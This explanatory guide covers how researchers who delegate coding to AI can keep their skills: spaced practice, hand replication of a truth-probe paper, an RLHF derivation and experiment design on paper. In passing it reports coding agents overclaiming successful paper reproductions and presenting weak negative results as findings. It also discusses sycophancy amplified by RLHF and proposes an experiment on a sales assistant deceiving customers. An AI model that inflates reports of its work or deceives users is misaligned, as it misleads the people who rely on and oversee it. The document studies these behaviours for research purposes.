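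A researcher who delegates code still uses some of the skill when they read loops, discuss them and think about why a run failed. Arthur and colleagues left out studies in which people mentally rehearsed the task during the break, because they counted rehearsal as practice. Researchers who delegate probably lose less than people who stop completely, but no study shows how much less. Researchers can check their own loss with little effort by writing a loop from an empty file now and another in six months, and comparing the errors.

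Arthur and colleagues also report that people lost 0.94 standard deviations when tested in the same place and in the same way as they had trained, and 2.07 when tested under changed conditions. The larger number is based on only four results, so its size is unreliable, but the direction fits earlier research on memory. This is a reason to practise with the libraries, editor and type of data that the person uses at work.

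### How long to wait between sessions

People usually remember more from two separate hours of practice than from two hours on one afternoon. This is called the spacing effect, and *Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks* (Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 317 experiments on it. Few of them tested people after more than a day, so Cepeda, Vul and others ran a much longer experiment, reported in *Spacing Effects in Learning* (2008).

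In one study, 1,354 people learned 32 obscure facts, such as which European nation eats the most spicy Mexican food (Norway). In the first session, they kept answering until they had got each fact right once. They reviewed the facts between a few minutes and 105 days later, trying to answer each question twice and seeing the correct answer after every attempt. The final test came 7, 35, 70 or 350 days after the review. Because everyone got the same amount of review, differences between the groups came from the timing.

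| Time from review to test | Best gap between the two sessions | Gap as a share of that time | Gain in recall over no gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3 days | 43% | 10% |
| 35 days | 8 days | 23% | 59% |
| 70 days | 12 days | 17% | 111% |
| 350 days | 27 days | 8% | 77% |

The longer people need to remember something, the longer they should wait before reviewing it, although the best wait grows more slowly than the time until the test. Waiting too long hurt memory much less than reviewing too soon. The best gaps are estimates from curves fitted to the data, and the gains are for the best gap that Cepeda and colleagues tested, relative to an immediate review.

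### A six-month schedule for one training loop

Suppose someone wants to be able to write a training loop without AI six months from now. None of the 2008 tests came after 180 days, but Cepeda and colleagues fitted a formula to their results that covers the whole range. With *g* for the days between the two sessions and *t* for the days from the review to the test, it reads:

```
recall = A × (0.011t + 1)^(−R)
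A = 0.760 + 0.240 × e^(−0.017g)
R = 1 + 0.092 × [ln(g + 1) − 3.453]²
```

*A* is recall straight after the review. It falls as the gap grows, because people forget more before the review than the review can repair. *R* is the rate of forgetting after the review, and it is lowest for a gap of about 31 days. The best gap is a compromise between the two. Setting *t* to 180 and trying different gaps gives these predictions:

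| Gap before the review | Predicted recall 180 days later |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 16% |
| 1 week | 27% |
| 3 weeks | 31% |
| 6 weeks | 29% |
| 60 days | 27% |
| 105 days | 23% |

The formula gives a best gap of 21 or 22 days, while a straight line between the best gaps for 70 and 350 days gives 18. In a separate laboratory study with 150 people and a test after six months, Cepeda and colleagues found that a one-month gap worked best of those they tried. Three weeks is therefore a fair default, but the exact timing matters little, since the formula predicts that a review after one week works as well as one after two months.

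It also predicts that people forget more than two thirds of the facts even with the best timing. Remembering the rest might be enough for trivia, but a training loop won't run with most of its steps missing, so a newcomer needs a series of reviews rather than one. The gap before the first review should start only after the newcomer has written a working loop without help, because the people in the experiment had answered every question correctly once before their gap began. Getting to that point may take several sessions close together.

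| Day | Newcomer | Experienced researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 14 | Studies a commented loop, rebuilds it with lines missing, then writes one from an empty file | Writes a loop from an empty file on day 0 |
| 21 | | Writes another for a different model or dataset |
| 35, 56, 77, 98, 119, 140 and 161 | Writes a loop for a new model or dataset each time | Practises only if day 21 went badly |
| 180 | Writes a loop for an unfamiliar task | Writes a loop for an unfamiliar task |

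At two hours per session, the newcomer spends 14 hours on the seven reviews, and the experienced researcher spends six hours in all. Every session should end with a comparison against a loop that is known to work, just as the correct answer followed each question in the experiment.

The lighter schedule assumes that someone who has written dozens of loops forgets them more slowly. Earlier reviews name overlearning (practice beyond the first success) as the most important protection against decay. Arthur and colleagues found only a small effect, but few of their results included information on it. The assumption is therefore reasonable but unproven, and results on day 180 will test it. Someone who does clearly worse on day 180 than on day 21 should add a session around the third month.

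The laboratory result applies better to some parts of this skill than to others. Remembering the order of the steps, or the name of the function that clears the gradients, is similar to remembering that Norway likes spicy food. Fitting the loop to an unfamiliar model also requires reasoning. Working out why the error has stopped falling depends on having seen many failures, and experiments on trivia don't show how to space those. The experiment also had only two sessions, so repeating the three-week gap seven times is an extrapolation. In an earlier study that Cepeda and colleagues describe, four people relearned foreign vocabulary over several years and remembered more with 56 days between sessions than with shorter gaps. A newcomer who is doing well could therefore let the gaps lengthen, and would lose little by it as long as the first loops worked.

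### Five tests for a practice format

A team that is choosing between formats, or inventing its own, can hold each of them to the same five tests.

- The person has to produce something by recall or reasoning, such as code, a diagnosis or a control condition. Reading finished work and approving it fails.
- The person learns what they got wrong in the same session or soon after, including mistakes that don't crash the program.
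- The exercise comes back after at least a week, and after about three weeks if the skill has to last for six months.
- The person can finish most of the task, with effort, after a brief explanation. Beginners see a worked example first, and people who already know the steps do not.
- The task resembles what the person has to do at work, with the same tools and the same kind of data. For someone whose main job is checking an agent's code, that means some of the practice has to be checking.

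## How does an AI-free replication of a published result work?

In an AI-free replication, a researcher practises on a real research task whose result is already known. They compare their numbers with the published ones and only then look at the paper's code.

Writing the code from the paper takes longer than running the authors' code, but the replicator then has to find gaps in the paper that the authors' code can hide. *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, in The Gradient, cites Chris Drummond's argument that rerunning an author's code is desirable but not enough for good science. If other people can't get the result without the code, the paper may have left out whatever produced it.

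Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of language models and mentors newcomers to the field, put replicating and extending a paper first among the starter projects he recommended in September 2025. He suggested, for example, repeating the truth probes from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) on a newer model and then trying to break them. He doesn't ask people to do this without AI. He thinks it is a mistake for researchers to leave AI out of their everyday coding, but wants people to use it only as a tutor while they are learning. The AI-free rule is based on the trials in which people who got finished answers from an AI learned less.

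The procedure has eight steps.

| Step | What the researcher does | Skill it calls on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose | Picks one result that is cheap to compute | Finding the comparison that carries a paper's claim |
| 2. Read | Lists every choice the method section leaves open | Reading a method critically |
| 3. Predict | Writes down the published figure and how large a gap would count as a failure | Deciding in advance what would count against a result |
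| 4. Set a limit | Fixes the hours, and what to drop if they run short | Planning |
| 5. Code | Writes everything from the method section alone | Implementation and debugging |
| 6. Compare | Puts the two figures side by side | Judging whether a gap matters |
| 7. Open the authors' code | Lists each place where it differs from their own | Noticing unstated choices |
| 8. Explain | Changes one difference at a time and reruns | Tracing a number to its cause |

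The last column is inferred from what each step requires. No published trial seems to have measured what people gain from replicating papers by hand.

### One result, because a whole paper takes too long

The best evidence on how long replication takes comes from *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a test built for AI agents. The researchers recruited eight people who had or were working towards a PhD in machine learning and gave them four papers from a 2024 conference. Three people attempted each paper without access to the authors' code. The researchers scored the attempts against long checklists written with the original authors. After a week, only the best attempt at each paper continued. On the three papers that received 48 hours of work, the best attempts met 41.4% of the checklist requirements, weighted by importance.

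The participants could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so people working without AI might need longer. The 48 hours also include time when experiments ran overnight unattended, and the participants worked on the papers they felt most confident about, so the baseline isn't a clean estimate of unaided time. Still, if trained people with AI help cannot finish half a paper in 48 hours, a practice exercise should cover one result.

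*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents can reproduce 100 recent papers, has a good rule for choosing which experiment to replicate. For each paper, it uses the reported experiment that needs the fewest resources but still establishes the central claim. The published value and the margin for success are fixed before any agent starts.

A practitioner should also prefer a result that other people have confirmed. Otherwise, a beginner whose numbers don't match cannot easily tell whether the mistake is theirs or the paper's. Salunkhe and colleagues cite Edward Raff, who tried to reproduce 255 papers without the original code and succeeded with 162.

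The truth probe does well on both counts. Marks and Tegmark asked whether language models consistently represent the truth or falsehood of simple statements, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China". Several other groups had trained similar probes. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) later reproduced the effect in a tiny model, using training data in which true statements tend to appear near other true statements. A probe that fails completely on easy statements therefore probably has a bug.

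Marks and Tegmark used three sizes of Meta's open LLaMA-2 model. The smallest has seven billion parameters and runs on a single graphics card, and an appendix gives its accuracy for each combination of training and test data. This makes the smallest model a better first target than the newer model Nanda suggests. A low score on a newer model could come from the model or from the code, because there is no published figure to compare it against.

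### What the probe computes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes for one token after one layer. In the seven-billion-parameter model the list has 4,096 numbers, so each statement becomes a point in 4,096-dimensional space. A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of those numbers and labels the statement true or false depending on whether the sum is above or below a threshold.

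Researchers often find the weights with logistic regression, a standard fitting method. Marks and Tegmark propose a simpler recipe that needs no fitting:

```
d = (mean activation of true statements) − (mean activation of false statements)
m = mean activation of all statements
score(x) = d · (x − m)
```

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products. A positive score means "true".

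Suppose each activation has only two numbers, half the training statements are true, and the activations average (5, 6) for true statements and (3, 2) for false ones. Then *d* is (2, 4) and *m* is (4, 4). A new statement with the activation (6, 5) scores 2 × (6 − 4) + 4 × (5 − 4) = 8, so the probe labels it true.

Leaving out *m* is a typical silent bug. Without it, the average false statement scores 2 × 3 + 4 × 2 = 14, and the average true one scores 34. The probe labels nearly everything true and gets 50% of a balanced test set right. Someone who looks only at the accuracy might conclude that small models don't represent truth, but printing a few dozen scores will show that they are all positive, which suggests a missing subtraction.

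### Reading for what the method leaves open

Before writing any code, the researcher goes through the method section and lists the choices that the code will have to make. For the truth probe, the list might look like this:

- **Token.** Marks and Tegmark take the activation at the full stop that ends the statement. When they used the last word instead, the statements sometimes clustered by that word, so that everything ending in "China" sat together whether or not it was true.
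- **Layer.** They name layer 15 for the 13-billion model as an example. For the smaller model, the researcher has to work out the layer from the appendix charts or try several. The general pattern held across a wide range of middle layers.
- **Centring.** A footnote mentions that they always centre the data, which is the subtraction of *m*. When a probe trained on cities meets statements about Spanish words, the researcher must decide whether to subtract the cities' mean or the Spanish words' own. The natural reading is that each dataset loses its own mean.
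- **Correction.** When they test on held-out statements from the training dataset, they use a second formula that adjusts for how the activations vary. On other datasets they use the plain one.

Two of these are in footnotes, where a hurried reader would miss them. An agent would also make all four choices, but it might not tell the researcher that there were choices to make.

### The expected figure and the time limit

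The researcher next writes down the published accuracy and a tolerance. Difference-in-means has no random starting point, so with the same model, statements, token and layer, the accuracy can vary only because of small numerical differences and which 80% of the data was used for training. A gap of more than a point or two then probably means that the replication's setup differs from the published one.

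If the researcher has rebuilt the test statements from the paper's description, chance has a larger effect on the score. With 354 statements, the size of one of the paper's Spanish datasets, and an accuracy near 90%, sampling alone can move the score about three points either way. A two-point gap from the published score would therefore mean little, but a ten-point gap would need an explanation.

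A stricter version hides the published figure until the comparison, because people who know the target are tempted to stop debugging as soon as they hit it, even if two mistakes have cancelled out. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) does this with AI agents, which get a paper with one chart blacked out and must reproduce that chart. When a person is doing the replication, a colleague can black out the chart with a PDF editor.

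Falck and colleagues also give their agents 60 minutes and ask for the most faithful scaled-down version when the full experiment doesn't fit. That rule is sensible for people too. One working day is probably enough for the truth probe, within the one to five days Nanda suggests for small projects. If time runs short, the researcher can drop datasets but should keep the comparison that tests the claim.

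### Writing the code, with checks along the way

The most common mistake by the agents in RECLAIM, made in 63 of 400 runs, was writing a method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. The successful runs tended to check a rebuilt part before using computing time. Nobody has shown that people fail in the same way, but checking early takes little effort.

Rebuilding one of the paper's datasets makes a good first check and doesn't require the original data files. The dataset contains statements of the form "x is larger than y", with both numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, no multiples of ten, and no number compared with itself. That leaves 45 numbers and 45 × 44 = 1,980 statements, the number Marks and Tegmark report. A researcher who gets 2,352 has forgotten to leave out 60, 70, 80 and 90. The city statements are harder to rebuild because they rely on a hand-picked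 list of well-known countries, so a colleague might download that one file and pass it on without the code.

### A confound and the control that exposes it

A confound is something that varies along with the thing being measured and can produce the same result. In the toy example, suppose the first number tracks truth and the second tracks how closely the city and the country are associated. In plain statements the two always agree, because a true statement such as "Paris is in France" pairs a city with its own country, and a false one such as "Paris is in Japan" doesn't.

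Negated statements separate truth from association. "Paris is not in Japan" is true but has a weak association, so its activation might be (5, 2). The probe scores it 2 × 1 + 4 × (−2) = −6 and labels it false. "Paris is not in France" is false but has a strong association, so its activation might be (3, 6). The probe scores it 6 and labels it true. The probe was perfect on plain statements but gets every negated one wrong, because most of its weight is on association.

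The control is to test on negated statements, and adding them to the training data fixes the problem. The true statements, plain and negated, then average (5, 4) and the false ones (3, 4), so *d* becomes (2, 0) and no longer has an association component.

Real models do something similar. In the early layers of the 13-billion model, Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements about cities separated in opposite directions depending on whether the statements were plain or negated. The directions lined up only in later layers. Training probes on both kinds of statement improved accuracy on other datasets. They also tested whether a probe was only detecting probable text. In the largest model, truth and probability correlated at 0.85 for plain city statements and −0.63 for negated ones, since "France" is the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in". Probes trained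 only to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets where truth and probability diverged, so probability alone cannot explain the results.

Building the dataset can introduce another confound. Suppose that 200 true statements end in "China", because it has many large cities, and that the researcher picks countries for the false statements evenly from a list, so that only ten of those end in "China". Then about 95% of the statements ending in "China" are true, and a probe can gain accuracy by recognising the word. Marks and Tegmark avoided this by sampling countries for the false statements in proportion to how often they appeared in true ones. They describe this in one sentence of an appendix, and a person writing the code is far more likely to see why it matters after making the mistake.

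None of these controls separates truth from what people commonly believe, as Marks and Tegmark acknowledge. Once the replication matches the published result, a good extension is to work out what data would separate the two.

### Comparing, then opening the authors' code

Suppose the probe gets 96% on held-out city statements, close to the published figure, but falls 15 points short of the published figure on Spanish words. The researcher writes down their best guess at the cause before opening the repository. They might find that its code uses a different layer, a different random split, and a separate mean for each test set. They then change these one at a time to see which closes the gap.

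If the difference comes from the separate mean, the researcher has learned that the method needs many test statements of the same kind, with a fair mix of true and false, because it subtracts the test set's own mean. A lie detector that reads a single conversation would have no such set, so the published accuracy could overstate how well it works in use. If the difference comes from the random split, a brief note is enough.

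When a replication disagrees with the original code, the replication is sometimes right. Starace and colleagues found that the original code for the papers in their benchmark was often incomplete or contained bugs, and in RECLAIM the released settings for seven papers differed from those in the text.

### Replicating one's own experiments

Nanda also recommends re-implementing a key experiment by hand before writing up the results if AI wrote most of its code, to check for AI bugs in the original code. The researcher can follow the same steps, working from their own description of the experiment instead of a published paper. If they cannot write the code from that description, the write-up is missing something that readers will need too.

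Coding models have improved a great deal since September 2025. In December 2025 he added a note that points to a more pragmatic approach to research, but his guide still recommends both replication and re-implementation. Fewer simple bugs would weaken his stated reason, but the AI could still correctly build a slightly different experiment from the one the researcher had in mind. Writing the code again is a good way to catch this. A second AI might also catch it, with less work for the researcher, if the researcher's description is precise enough. As practice, this version is the easiest to justify to a manager, because the researcher also checks a result that the team is about to publish.

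### Agents can replicate papers cheaply

In summer 2026, Hugging Face ran a public challenge in which people pointed coding agents at papers from the ICML conference. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) offered $20 in computing credit to each of the first 750 participants who asked. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days, and that automated judges counted 266 as fully reproduced. In RECLAIM, one attempt cost $12.21 on average. The best agent reproduced 41% of papers whose authors had released code, data and trained models, but the best rate fell to 15% when agents had to write the code themselves. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of the cost, so the strongest agents of 2026 would probably do better.

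In early 2025, humans scored 41.4% on three PaperBench papers, while the best agent scored 26.6% on the same papers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) lists that comparison among dated tests and found no later results for it. Claiming that people are still better at replication would be an unwise way to defend the format.

A team that only wants to know whether a paper holds up should therefore have an AI agent try the replication first. The case for replicating it by hand depends on whether someone still needs to judge the agent's answer. In the Hugging Face challenge, independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. In RECLAIM, one agent claimed 43 successful reproductions and the auditor confirmed ten of its runs, while another claimed 19 and the auditor confirmed 27. The auditor was a language model whose verdicts agreed fairly well with those of three human graders,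 so AI can evidently do part of the checking too. People were still needed to establish that the auditor was reliable, which takes fewer people than doing all the checking by hand but at least as much skill.

### Does it train judgement?

In a replication, somebody else has already chosen the question, data, controls and analysis. Practising only implementation becomes less useful as agents take over more of it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, six days and $3,000 in model credits. The agents did all the engineering without help. The papers' original authors still rejected both results, because the agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, presented weak negative results as findings, and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. This is early evidence,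 since the study covered only two papers and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work. But it suggests that researchers most need to keep the skills of choosing questions and knowing when evidence is good enough, and copying a published experiment gives little practice in choosing questions.

Falck and colleagues argue that replication involves more judgement than that, because papers leave out so much that filling the gaps takes the same kind of exploration as original research. The truth probe partly supports their view, since decisions about centring, layers and false countries all require thinking about what could make the result misleading. But these decisions are small, and someone else has already shown that the experiment is worth doing.

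Nanda tells beginners to work first on writing and debugging experiments, which gives feedback within hours, and to borrow their early questions from existing papers, because learning to come up with good research ideas takes months. Replication is therefore still a sensible first format for a newcomer. A researcher who has written dozens of probes would get less from another one, unless they are about to rely on an unfamiliar method or publish an experiment that an AI wrote. They could make the exercise harder by reading only the paper's question and designing their own controls before looking at the published ones.

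## What do hand derivations and designing experiments on paper train?

A researcher who replicates a paper uses its formulas and experiment design without having to work them out. Hand derivations teach where a formula comes from, and designing experiments on paper gives practice in planning new ones. These exercises take only an hour or so.

### Deriving the policy that RLHF aims for

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train language models. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to score answers by how much people would prefer them, and developers train the language model to get a high score, called the reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why developers don't maximise reward alone. If they did, the best policy would be to give the highest-scoring answer every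 time, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. So developers subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from the original model.

For one prompt, the quantity to maximise is:

```
J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )
```

- π is the policy, which gives each possible answer *y* a probability π(y). The sums run over all possible answers.
- r(y) is the reward for the answer, so the first sum is the expected reward.
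- π_ref is the reference policy, usually the model before this stage of training.
- The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π_ref. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.
- β is a positive number that sets how much reward a given move away from π_ref must earn.

*Learning When to Think* (2026) derives the best policy with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard way to maximise something under a constraint. The constraint here is that the probabilities add up to one, so the researcher adds λ(Σπ(y) − 1) to J and sets the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero:

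```
r(y) − β [ log π(y) − log π_ref(y) + 1 ] + λ = 0
```

The 1 in the bracket comes from differentiating π log π with the product rule. Rearranging gives:

```
log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + (λ/β − 1)
```

The last bracket is the same for every answer, so after exponentiating it becomes a constant, and the constraint fixes its value:

```
π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z
Z     = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)
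```

Each answer's reference probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. The normaliser Z then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Setting a derivative to zero doesn't show that the result is a maximum. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a proof that needs no calculus. Taking the logarithm of π* and solving for the reward gives r(y) = β[log π*(y) − log π_ref(y) + log Z]. Substituting this into J cancels the π_ref terms:

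```
J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)
```

KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are equal. So π* is the only policy that maximizes J, and the maximum value of J is β log Z. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same argument.

### The same result with two answers

Suppose that a model has only two possible answers and that β is 1.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
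| Reference probability | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 |
| exp(r/β) | 1 | 2.718 |
| Reference probability × exp(r/β) | 0.8 | 0.544 |
| Divided by Z = 1.344 | 0.595 | 0.405 |

The expected reward of this policy is 0.405. Its KL divergence from the reference is 0.595 × log(0.595/0.8) + 0.405 × log(0.405/0.2), or about 0.109. J is therefore about 0.295, which matches log 1.344, as the proof requires.

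Other policies score lower, as they should. Keeping the reference policy gives 0.2, choosing A and B equally often gives 0.277, and always choosing B gives −0.609.

### What the derivation helps someone notice

Dymetman lists control theory, reinforcement learning and language-model training among the fields that arrived at this formula separately. An AI that has read those papers will rarely get the textbook proof wrong. Mistakes are more likely when someone, or an AI, turns the formula into code or combines it with another paper's notation. These are some of the possible ones in the two-answer example:

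| Mistake | Probability of B | Correct value | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out π_ref | 0.731 | 0.405 | With equal rewards, the policy should stay at 0.8 and 0.2 but becomes 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Counting π_ref twice | 0.145 | 0.405 | The rewarded answer has become less likely than before |
| Swapping the two policies in the KL term | 0.447 | 0.405 | J is 0.292, slightly below β log Z |
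| Using exp(βr) with β = 2 | 0.649 | 0.292 | A heavier penalty has moved the policy further from the reference |

Counting π_ref twice is easy in code that draws answers from the reference model and reweights them. Answer A already makes up about 80% of the samples, so each sample needs only the weight exp(r/β). Multiplying that weight by π_ref produces the 0.145.

The mistake in the last row comes from a difference in convention between papers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) multiplies the KL term by 1/β instead of β, so exp(βr) is correct there. Either convention works if used consistently, but code that takes the penalty from one paper and the formula from another is wrong. The example with β = 1 cannot catch this because both versions then give the same answer, so a good test uses a different value of β.

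Published papers contain slips of this kind too. Korbak and colleagues discuss a model that should never curse. They multiply each text's original probability by a number *b*, which they set to 1 if the text contains a curse and 0 otherwise, and then conclude that texts with curses get probability zero. Most readers will see what the paper means, but code that followed this definition would give probability zero to every text without a curse.

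The derivation also helps predict what training will do. Shapira and colleagues use the formula to study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They show that training makes agreement more common on a prompt exactly when the average of exp(r/β), in the notation above, is higher for answers that agree with the user than for answers that correct them.

That can happen even if agreeing answers have the lower average reward. Suppose every correcting answer gets a reward of 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers get 0 and the tenth gets 5. The agreeing answers average 0.5. But with β = 1, their average of exp(r/β) is 15.7, compared with 2.7 for the correcting answers, so training increases sycophancy. With β = 10, the averages are 1.06 for agreeing answers and 1.11 for correcting ones, so training reduces it. A researcher who tested only a lightly trained model, or compared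 only average rewards, would draw the wrong conclusion about a heavily trained one.

A good follow-up is to subtract the formula for one answer from the formula for another. Z cancels, leaving the difference in reward written in terms of the two policies alone. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on people's comparisons without a separate reward model, starts from this step.

The feedback is quick, because a numerical example or a published proof can expose a mistake within minutes. The benefit for later research is much less certain, as no trial appears to have tested whether people who derive formulas find more errors in experiments. Anyone can run the checks in the table, or ask an AI to run them, without being able to prove anything, but somebody has to know that a heavier penalty should pull the policy back towards the reference before they think of testing it. Deriving every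 formula in a paper would be hard to justify, but deriving only those that a researcher's own code depends on, and repeating the exercise a few weeks later as retrieval practice, takes less time.

### A page to fill in before asking an AI

The paper design exercise needs a concrete question. Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model working as a shop assistant deceives customers more often when its instructions include a sales target. The model has a product sheet. An answer counts as deceptive if it contradicts the sheet even though the model reports the sheet correctly when someone asks it neutrally. Before consulting an AI, the researcher fills in one page:

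| Line | What it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | One claim that could turn out to be false | A sales target raises the rate of deceptive answers from about 10% to about 15% |
| Rival explanations | Other ways to get the same result | Longer instructions confuse the model; a target leads to longer answers, which contain more claims; the grader sees the target and becomes suspicious |
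| Control | A comparison that rules out the rivals | Equally long instructions with a target for customers served; a grader who sees only the answer and the product sheet |
| Prediction | A number and a probability | 60% that the gap is at least three points |
| Sample size | The calculation and its assumptions | About 680 answers per arm (each of the two groups in the comparison) |
| Stopping result | What would end the project | An observed gap below 1.7 points |

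The researcher then matches each rival explanation to a control. In this example, the equally long instructions control for the first rival and the restricted grader controls for the third, but nothing controls for longer answers. The researcher could hold answer length constant or count deceptive claims instead of deceptive answers. Finding this gap on paper takes much less work than finding it after the experiment.

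### How many answers are enough?

The sample size depends on the smallest difference worth detecting and on two error rates. A 5% significance level means that, if the sales target has no effect, the test will wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. A power of 80% means that, if the true rates are 10% and 15%, the test will detect the difference 80% of the time. The usual approximation for the number of answers in each arm is:

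```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₂ − p₁)²
  = 7.85 × [ 0.09 + 0.1275 ] / 0.0025
  ≈ 683
```

The 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and the 0.84 to the power. Slightly different versions of the formula give 686, so "about 680" is precise enough.

With only 100 answers per arm, power falls to about 19%, so the experiment would miss a real five-point gap about four times out of five. If the real gap is 2.5 points, the required sample rises to about 2,500 answers per arm.

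The same numbers determine which result would end the project. With 683 answers per arm, the 95% confidence interval extends about 3.3 points on either side of the observed gap, so it excludes a true gap of five points if the observed gap is below 1.7 points. Stopping below 1.7 points would end the project about 85% of the time if the target had no effect, and about 3% of the time if the true gap were five points.

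A calculator or an AI can do this arithmetic. The researcher practises choosing the inputs and questioning the assumptions, two of which often fail:

- **The answers are independent.** Suppose each arm has its own 20 customer questions and the model answers each one 34 times. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.1, the 680 answers carry about as much information as 158 independent ones. Using the same questions in both arms removes much of this problem.
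- **The grader is right.** Suppose the grader misses 20% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. The measured rates become 12.5% and 16.25%, the gap shrinks to 3.75 points, and each arm needs about 1,370 answers.

### Comparing the page with an AI's design

Once the page is complete, the researcher gives an AI the research question, but not the page, and asks for a design. An AI that has seen the page may simply build on it, which would hide what it would have missed. The researcher then logs the differences. For the sales example, the log might look like this:

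| Design point | Researcher's page | AI's design | How to check whether it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader cannot see the instructions | Included | Missing | Regrade 100 answers with the instructions visible |
| Fixed answer length | Missing | Included | Compare answers of similar length |
| Same questions in both arms | Missing | Included | Measure how much the rate varies between questions |
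| Result that would end the project | Included | Missing | No quick check |

The last column matters because an AI can easily list 20 possible confounds, most of which may make no difference, so counting missed items would make the AI look better than it is. After ten or so pages, the researcher can look for repeated omissions, such as forgetting about the grader, to learn what to practise. The researcher can also use the best parts of both designs in the real experiment.

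### Does thinking before asking an AI help?

Two experiments have tested the order directly, though neither involved researchers or experiment design.

In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to list ideas supporting a health claim. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the other half first had to write at least three ideas of their own. The second group's ideas overlapped less with the AI's suggestions (similarity score 0.65 against 0.90, p = 0.006). This group also produced more ideas on average (5.6 against 3.9), but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.063), and neither was the difference in the variety of each person's ideas.

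Nobody rated whether the ideas were good. Some of the lower overlap is also unsurprising, because people cannot copy suggestions that they have not yet seen. The study therefore supports writing the page first as a way to keep one's ideas independent of the AI's, but not as a way to get better ones. (The paper also offers some practice in checking. It prints a test statistic of 4.778 for the overlap, but its own averages and standard deviations give about 2.9, which is the value that matches the reported p.)

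*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) came closer to testing judgement. In the study, 393 adults acted as city councillors and decided whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water pollution it had caused. They read seven documents of varying reliability and wrote an essay defending their decision. Each participant had either 10 or 30 minutes, with access to a GPT-4o chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. The essay score mainly counted valid arguments and references to the documents.

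| Access to the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 30 minutes, people who worked alone first tended to write better essays, but with 10 minutes the order reversed. The reversal is statistically significant (p < 0.001 for the interaction between timing and available time), but the individual gaps at 30 minutes are not significant after correction for comparing several groups. Zhi and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a medium-sized effect with 80% power, so the study could easily miss smaller ones.

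For the design page, the more useful comparison is between late access to the chatbot and no access. At 30 minutes, the two groups scored almost the same, but the late group's arguments were less one-sided (a gap of 3.42 between arguments for and against, compared with 4.41, p < 0.05). Some people in the late group first wrote only arguments against the offer, then added arguments for it after asking the chatbot. Something similar might happen when a researcher who likes a hypothesis asks an AI for rival explanations after writing their own.

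Osmani (2026), in *Don't Outsource the Learning*, advises programmers to write down what they think the problem is before asking an AI for a fix. He cites a CHI 2026 study, apparently this one, in which early access to an AI led to worse decisions, but he leaves out that the effect reversed under time pressure. A researcher with a deadline in an hour might do better to ask the AI first, and a team should not expect much from a ten-minute design exercise.

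Each participant did only one such task, so neither experiment shows whether people got better at that kind of work. The evidence on learning comes from mathematics teaching. According to Zhi and colleagues, a study by Kumar and others found that AI explanations improved test results most when students had attempted the problems first. It is reasonable to expect the same of experiment design, but nobody seems to have tested it.

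### Predictions give faster feedback than designs do

Nanda recommends a short exercise that fits the page's second line. Before testing a hypothesis, the researcher sets a five-minute timer and lists the ways it could be false, then turns those into experiments. He also suggests pausing before any experiment that takes more than 30 minutes to ask whether a faster one would give the same information. The timed exercise has a clear end point, but it doesn't show the researcher which possibilities they missed. Comparing the list with a colleague's or an AI's partly fixes that.

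In *My research process*, Nanda advises researchers to write down explicit predictions, review how accurate they were and work out what they missed. The prediction line on the design page makes this easy. One way to score a prediction is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A 60% prediction scores 0.16 if it comes true and 0.36 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

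A few predictions aren't enough to judge a researcher's calibration. Someone whose 70% predictions are perfectly calibrated will typically get 12 to 16 out of 20 right, so a single month's results may be mostly luck. Researchers can collect data faster by making several predictions per experiment, including dull ones such as the accuracy of a baseline.

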